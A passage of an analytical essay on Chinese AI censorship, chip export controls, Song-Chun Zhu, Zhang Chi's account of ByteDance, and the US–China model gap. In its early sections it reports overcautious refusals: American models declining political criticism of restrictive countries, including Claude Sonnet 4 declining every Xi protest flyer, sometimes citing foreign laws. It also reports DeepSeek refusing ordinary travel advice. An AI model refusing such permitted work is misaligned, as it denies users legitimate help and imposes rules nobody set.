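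These comparisons make deliberate restriction the most likely main cause, but Pan and Xu say that an observational study cannot show that regulation caused the refusals. The two explanations also overlap, because a company that deliberately removes forbidden material before training leaves a gap in the data. Still, the law requires Chinese companies to censor, and they must pass political tests before release, so accidental refusals would be surprising.

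Studies of American models suggest that training text can slant an answer without any instruction from a censor. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, describes research in Nature on how Chinese state media enter training data. The researchers trained Llama 2 further on 6,400 state-scripted news items, and it then gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original model nearly 80 percent of the time. GPT-4o's answers about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable in Chinese than in English in 84 percent of comparisons. However, GPT-4o hardly ever refused a question in Pan and Xu's study, so such a slant does not by itself lead to refusals.

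Refusals can have other causes. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions, sent requests from Australia to ten models, nearly all of them American. Osmonbekov reports that the models refused 34 percent of requests for political criticism concerning five countries that restrict speech, including China, and 14 percent concerning five freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 declined all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused nothing. No Chinese regulator had told the American companies to refuse these requests. Some refusals mentioned the laws of the country concerned, as if they applied to a user in Australia.

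The Board asked for flyers, which is different from asking what happened in 1989. Its results do not show that American and Chinese models are equivalent, but they do weaken any argument for a government order based only on a refusal. Sheehan's remark to Che and Wang also needs a small amendment, because a model may apply the limits of countries other than the one the user is in.

### Did censorship hold Chinese models back?

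Many observers in 2023 expected censorship to damage Chinese AI well beyond politics. Xu Chenggang predicted that Chinese models were unlikely to "approach the level of ChatGPT", according to ChinaFile. Yonadav Shavit, an AI researcher at Harvard, said nobody really knew how to train a model on most of the internet without it learning basic facts, The Decoder reported. Baidu would therefore have to limit its training data or use a filter so coarse that it interfered with other functions.

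DeepSeek's success in January 2025 showed the prediction was wrong. Its R1 model refused to discuss Tiananmen but still competed with the best American models. Chinese models have stayed near the front since, and any remaining gap has other plausible causes, such as chip supply.

A company can censor a chatbot without keeping forbidden facts out of its model. R1 sometimes began showing users its reasoning towards an accurate answer on a sensitive subject, then deleted the text and displayed a refusal. James Wang, a technology investor, told ChinaFile that Chinese and American developers use largely the same data. If so, censorship does little to worsen answers to coding problems or questions about eggs. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* likewise found the leading Chinese models close behind ChatGPT on questions that did not trigger censorship.

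Yaqiu Wang, a fellow at the University of Chicago, disagrees that the damage is limited to politics. She told ChinaFile that censorship also shapes what a model learns, so false information can spread to other subjects. In at least one case that may support her view, DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao. But this is an anecdote, and on the 30 less sensitive questions the Chinese models' answers were about as long as those of most American ones. A small general loss of quality could easily go unnoticed, since measuring it would require two versions of the same model, one of them trained without censorship.

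Baidu's advantage in Chinese did not last in the form Che and Wang observed. *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in November 2025 GPT-5.1 ranked first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 second and DeepSeek-V3.2 third on SuperCLUE, which ranks models on Chinese-language tasks. Ernie was not in the top five. Its good quatrain in 2023 counted in its favour, but was poor evidence of which country's models would later write the best Chinese.

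Censorship has not stopped Chinese models from spreading abroad. Three Chinese developers were consistently among the ten most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, in the second half of 2025. Most businesses want a chatbot to track an order or cancel a subscription, as the technology editor Carl Franzen pointed out to ChinaFile, and never ask it about Taiwan. Many Chinese companies also publish their models' weights, the internal numbers that determine the answers, so anyone can download and alter the models. Within weeks of the release of DeepSeek's R1, the American company Perplexity offered a version it said was free of political censorship. Some of the bias is harder to remove because it comes from training. Governments that banned DeepSeek from official devices mostly cited data security.

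It is uncertain how widely American businesses have adopted these models. ChinaFile cites an investor's estimate that 80 percent of the startups approaching his firm use a Chinese open model. It contrasts this with data from the financial company Ramp, which found that about 0.1 percent of US businesses subscribe to DeepSeek. Both numbers can be roughly right, because startups are not typical businesses and a company that downloads a free model has no subscription to count. Such a company's customers may not know that its product uses a Chinese model, and Pan and Xu warn that the model's political restrictions could reach those customers even if no one chose to pass them on.

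## How Che describes the competition between the United States and China

Both chatbot articles touched on competition with the United States. Sheehan told Che that Beijing wanted to lead in AI as well as control information, and Baidu compared Ernie with GPT-4. Che addressed the competition directly in an article on computer chips, a profile of the scientist Song-Chun Zhu and a podcast interview with a former researcher at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

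### Chips after the export controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration barred American companies and citizens from helping any Chinese company that was building chip technology above a set level of sophistication. The Trump administration's earlier measures had targeted particular companies, such as Huawei. In *‘De-Americanize’*, a May 2023 Times article, Che and Liu described how these export controls had affected China's chip industry in nearly seven months.

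Their main example is Yangtze Memory Technologies, or YMTC, a state-backed company that was building a factory in central China when the rules came in. Some employees with American citizenship left, and three American equipment suppliers stopped their shipments almost immediately. In August 2022 YMTC had been aiming to triple its share of world production to 13 percent by 2027, according to estimates by the market research firm Yole Group. By May the forecast for 2027 was 3 percent. Che and Liu call this a share of "global chip production", but YMTC makes NAND flash, the memory that stores data in phones, computers and servers, so the figures must be shares of that market.

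Meanwhile the state was spending heavily. The "Big Fund", a government investment fund that had gone dormant because of waste and corruption, put roughly $1.9 billion into YMTC in February 2023. Guangdong province set aside more than $70 billion for chip projects that year. China's two largest chip manufacturers announced billions of dollars of new investment in "mature" chips, the less advanced kind used in cars and household electronics, which the controls hardly affected. Chinese customers had long preferred foreign parts because they were better, but now were looking for domestic ones. Guangzhou Automobile Group bought 90 percent of its chips abroad and said it eventually wanted to buy all its chips from Chinese suppliers.

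Che and Liu concluded that the controls were hurting China's advanced chipmaking while speeding up investment in ordinary chips. Yole estimated that less than 1 percent of the chips in China were advanced enough for the controls to apply, but those include the chips that companies need to train large AI models. Handel Jones, a chip industry consultant, warned in the article that the lack of the best chipmaking tools could eventually hold back Chinese AI.

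The forecast for YMTC was badly wrong. Counterpoint Research (2026), another market research firm, put the company's share of NAND shipments at 14 percent in the second quarter of 2026, third in the world behind Samsung and SK Hynix. Kwon (2026), in the Korean news report *中 YMTC, IPO로 삼성·SK 추격 가속…낸드 출하량 세계 3위*, gives a later Counterpoint figure of 16.5 percent for the same quarter. YMTC ranked only fifth by revenue because it sells fewer of the expensive drives that businesses buy, but its revenue share was also 14 percent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global NAND Memory Market Share* (2026). Yole and Counterpoint may count differently, but that can hardly explain the difference between 3 percent and 14. Wang (2026) reports in *YMTC targets global NAND lead by 2027* that the company now wants to be the world's largest NAND supplier by the end of 2027.

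Part of the explanation is how YMTC builds its chips. It makes the memory cells on one silicon wafer and the control circuits on another, then bonds the two. According to Kwon, this has allowed it to stack more layers of memory using equipment it already had. The company also had some luck, because AI data centres bought so much storage in 2026 that the rest of the market ran short. Che and Liu could not have known any of this, but they presented the fall to 3 percent as certain, with no range or alternative. Their forecast that a domestic supply chain would grow held up better, though the growth has gone further than they expected.

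### Song-Chun Zhu's return to Beijing

The Guardian published Che's profile of Zhu on 16 September 2025. Zhu moved from China to the United States in 1992 for a doctorate at Harvard and later ran a leading AI research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, with grants from the Pentagon and other funders. In August 2020 he returned to China, where he now directs the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). He told Che that he went for the resources. Beijing offered him the chance to build the system he had in mind on a scale he could not hope for in America. Che also describes growing American suspicion of Chinese-born scientists, which gave many of them another reason to leave.

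Zhu also disagreed with the direction of AI research. Most of the field had accepted the scaling hypothesis, the idea that a neural network becomes more intelligent as developers give it more data and computing power. Zhu calls the result "big data, small task", because the system needs an enormous number of examples to learn something fairly narrow. He prefers "small data, big task", in which a machine would have to pursue a goal in an unfamiliar situation with little information. To do so, it would need some grasp of cause and effect, physical objects and what people want. He doubts that large language models will ever be able to do this.

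Che treats this view sympathetically and notes that some American researchers share Zhu's doubts, which grew louder after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in the summer of 2025. The best evidence against it comes from Che's later interview with Zhang Chi, *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*, in Into Asia. Zhang, who had been Zhu's doctoral student and then worked at BIGAI, agreed with Zhu that scaling is not the whole of intelligence, but called it "the only method that works across this entire field". He said that before ChatGPT, BIGAI had separate groups for vision, language, reasoning, robotics and other areas, which tried to apply Zhu's theory. The researchers at first doubted that ChatGPT's approach would work outside language, but within a few years every team was using transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models.

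This suggests that Zhu's alternative was not ready to replace the method he criticises, even in his own institute. It does not refute him, since a transformer could be one part of the system he wants.

In his profile of Zhu, Che mainly argues that the United States, after decades of attracting the world's best scientists, is now driving some of them away. The standfirst, the line under the headline that editors usually write, suggests that Zhu may hold the key to who "wins the global AI race", but little in the article supports that. Che also refers to an AI race, but he observes that intellectual curiosity and the prospect of personal glory may matter more to a scientist than national advantage.

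### Zhang Chi on why the gap is growing

Che recorded the interview with Zhang in April 2026. Zhang had just left for Peking University after a year at Seed, the ByteDance division that makes the models for Doubao, China's most-used chatbot. He had worked on mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs, and his team had reached silver-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. He told Che that Chinese companies were still far behind American ones and that the gap was growing.

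Zhang's general explanation was that Chinese companies improve their models too slowly, largely because they lack chips. His team used Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, while the fastest chips went to the teams responsible for the main stages of training. ByteDance also had Chinese chips, but Zhang did not think any team in a hurry trained models on them, because getting full performance from them was so hard. He had heard a rumour that Google could complete a full round of training in three months. ByteDance probably needed six. If both figures are right, Google can try out its ideas twice as often. Zhang had also interned at Google and remembered its internal software as much better.

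Zhang also criticized Chinese companies' data and brought up distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. A company that wants its model to learn mathematics can pay an expert to write long, correct solutions, or it can give the same problems to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and train on the answers. The second way is much cheaper and faster, and Zhang said many Chinese companies use it. But a company that relies on copying never builds its own system for producing good data. Zhang thought "we" had spent too much time on distillation and had become very good at it without gaining much of an advantage.

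The last problem reinforces itself. People trust the best American models with important work, and their feedback helps the companies improve those models. Chinese models started out weaker, so people gave them less demanding work and their makers learned less from it. Zhang, for example, used Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, and did not find Chinese models useful at all for the jobs that interested him.

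In his questions, Che assumes that American models are the standard. He suggested to Zhang that Chinese companies had been very good at catching up but had not innovated much. Zhang agreed about innovation but denied that they were catching up. Che asked why, when a year earlier people had been talking about a gap of a few months, and whether others in the field shared Zhang's view. Zhang said that his students and colleagues would, but that the heads of Zhipu and MiniMax, two recently listed AI companies, probably would not.

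That question was useful because Zhang's evidence was mostly his own experience. In other questions, Che suggested the answer himself, as when he said that slow training "presumably" had to do with chips. He also did not press Zhang much on distillation. Zhang said he could not be too explicit about the shortcuts companies took, and Che asked him to explain the term but not how much distillation ByteDance did.

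Che did not ask how anyone could measure whether the gap was growing. This is difficult because, as Zhang had explained earlier, Chinese companies practise "benchmaxxing", which means raising a model's scores on standard tests without making it equally good at real tasks. Seed had convinced itself by December 2024 that it had caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o, but DeepSeek's success then made it realise that its model was not good enough.

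### The gap since April 2026

Stanford's AI Index, which Futurism quotes, put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of its Chinese rival in March 2026. The figure comes from Arena, a ranking in which people compare chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. Zhang was mainly complaining about coding agents, which have to carry out long tasks with little help. A model could easily do well on Arena and badly as a coding agent, so the figure does not necessarily contradict Zhang.

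Later figures fit less well with a widening gap. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that Chinese models were 6 percent behind American models on leading tests in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. In July, The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* described American companies racing to stay slightly ahead of competitors that give their models away. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent by October, the lowest on record, though China Daily is a state newspaper with an obvious interest in the result.

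It is hard to tell from percentages like these what a model can do, so some analysts measure the gap in time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes the score of a model whose weights anyone can download and looks up when a publicly available proprietary model first reached it. On 3 December the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368, but an earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's level only 93 days before. The delay had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, compared with 130 days for DeepSeek's R1. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

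Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks a model can complete. Both studies compare open models with closed ones, not China with the United States, and neither can include unreleased models.

Zhang could reply that high scores are what benchmaxxing produces. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, August 2026) has the best answer. It says that nobody had used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, but that two newer Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and agent tasks that Anthropic had built its business on. Zhang had said Chinese models could not do this work, and he may have been right about the ones he had tried in April.

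His reasons have held up better than his conclusion. In *America and China*, published by Freedom Frequency in November, Dan Wang writes that the United States still has roughly seven times as much computing capacity as China. He puts the American lead at six to nine months, much longer than Raschka's estimate. Distillation is also still in dispute. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but analysts interviewed for Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026) said this was not the only explanation for the companies' progress.

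If copying did matter a great deal, the gap could widen again. Anthropic and OpenAI published articles in the autumn about their defences against distillation. *Podcast #21* (Lambert, 2026) lists these along with coverage of a new American rule on remote access, the practice that has let Chinese companies use restricted chips in data centres abroad. It is too early to see the effect of the defences or the rule in the scores. For now, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University seems about right in calling the gap "narrow and fragile", as quoted in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026).

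### Is it a race?

Some observers dispute the assumption behind all these comparisons, which is that China is trying to build the most capable model. Fortune (2026) published an argument in June that China aims to "industrialise" AI by getting it into as many businesses as possible, because its companies have less money and computing power than their American rivals. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a study by a US congressional commission, similarly describes a Chinese strategy of winning through wide adoption instead of a single breakthrough. The Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng, in *China's AI Strategy*, compares the American pursuit of machines that surpass humans to a quest for divine enlightenment.

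Zhu's sharper complaint is that the usual story benefits American companies. In an interview translated in *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, he argued that as long as people believe nobody can do without huge amounts of data, computing power and advanced chips, other countries lose confidence and invest less. International money then flows to the American technology giants, he said, which spend it on getting further ahead, so the belief helps make itself true. This is plausible, but the giants' share prices could have risen for many other reasons, and Zhu runs an institute whose purpose depends on there being another way.

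Both governments do compete. Beijing's 2017 AI plan set out to make China a global leader by 2030, as the Carnegie Endowment notes. Washington regards its lead as critical because it expects whoever controls the most advanced systems to dominate militarily and economically, according to DW. Zhu himself, as a member of China's top political advisory body, proposed in 2023 that the country treat AI with the urgency it had once given to nuclear weapons. It is therefore hard to maintain that American companies invented the rivalry, though none of this means that there is a finish line or that only one country can do well, which is what "race" suggests.

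Che's chip article shows the American and Chinese governments using subsidies and trade rules against each other. In one scene, Xi Jinping interrupts a delegate from a crane manufacturer to ask whether the chips in its cranes are Chinese. But much of the money in the article goes into ordinary chips, which have little to do with building the best AI model. The Zhu profile shows that the countries also compete for scientists, but that a scientist may move for his own reasons.

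Zhang's account suggests that Chinese companies are interested in the frontier. Seed's leaders wanted a model in the top tier worldwide, alongside ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but Zhang thought first place in China was more realistic. When Che asked whether the government pushed the company in a particular direction, Zhang said the company was a commercial business whose main goal was to catch up. It was competing with other Chinese companies as much as with American ones.

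The two sides also depend on each other more than the word "race" implies. Che asked whether Claude Code would help build future Chinese models. Zhang thought so, because ByteDance's international divisions could legally use it.
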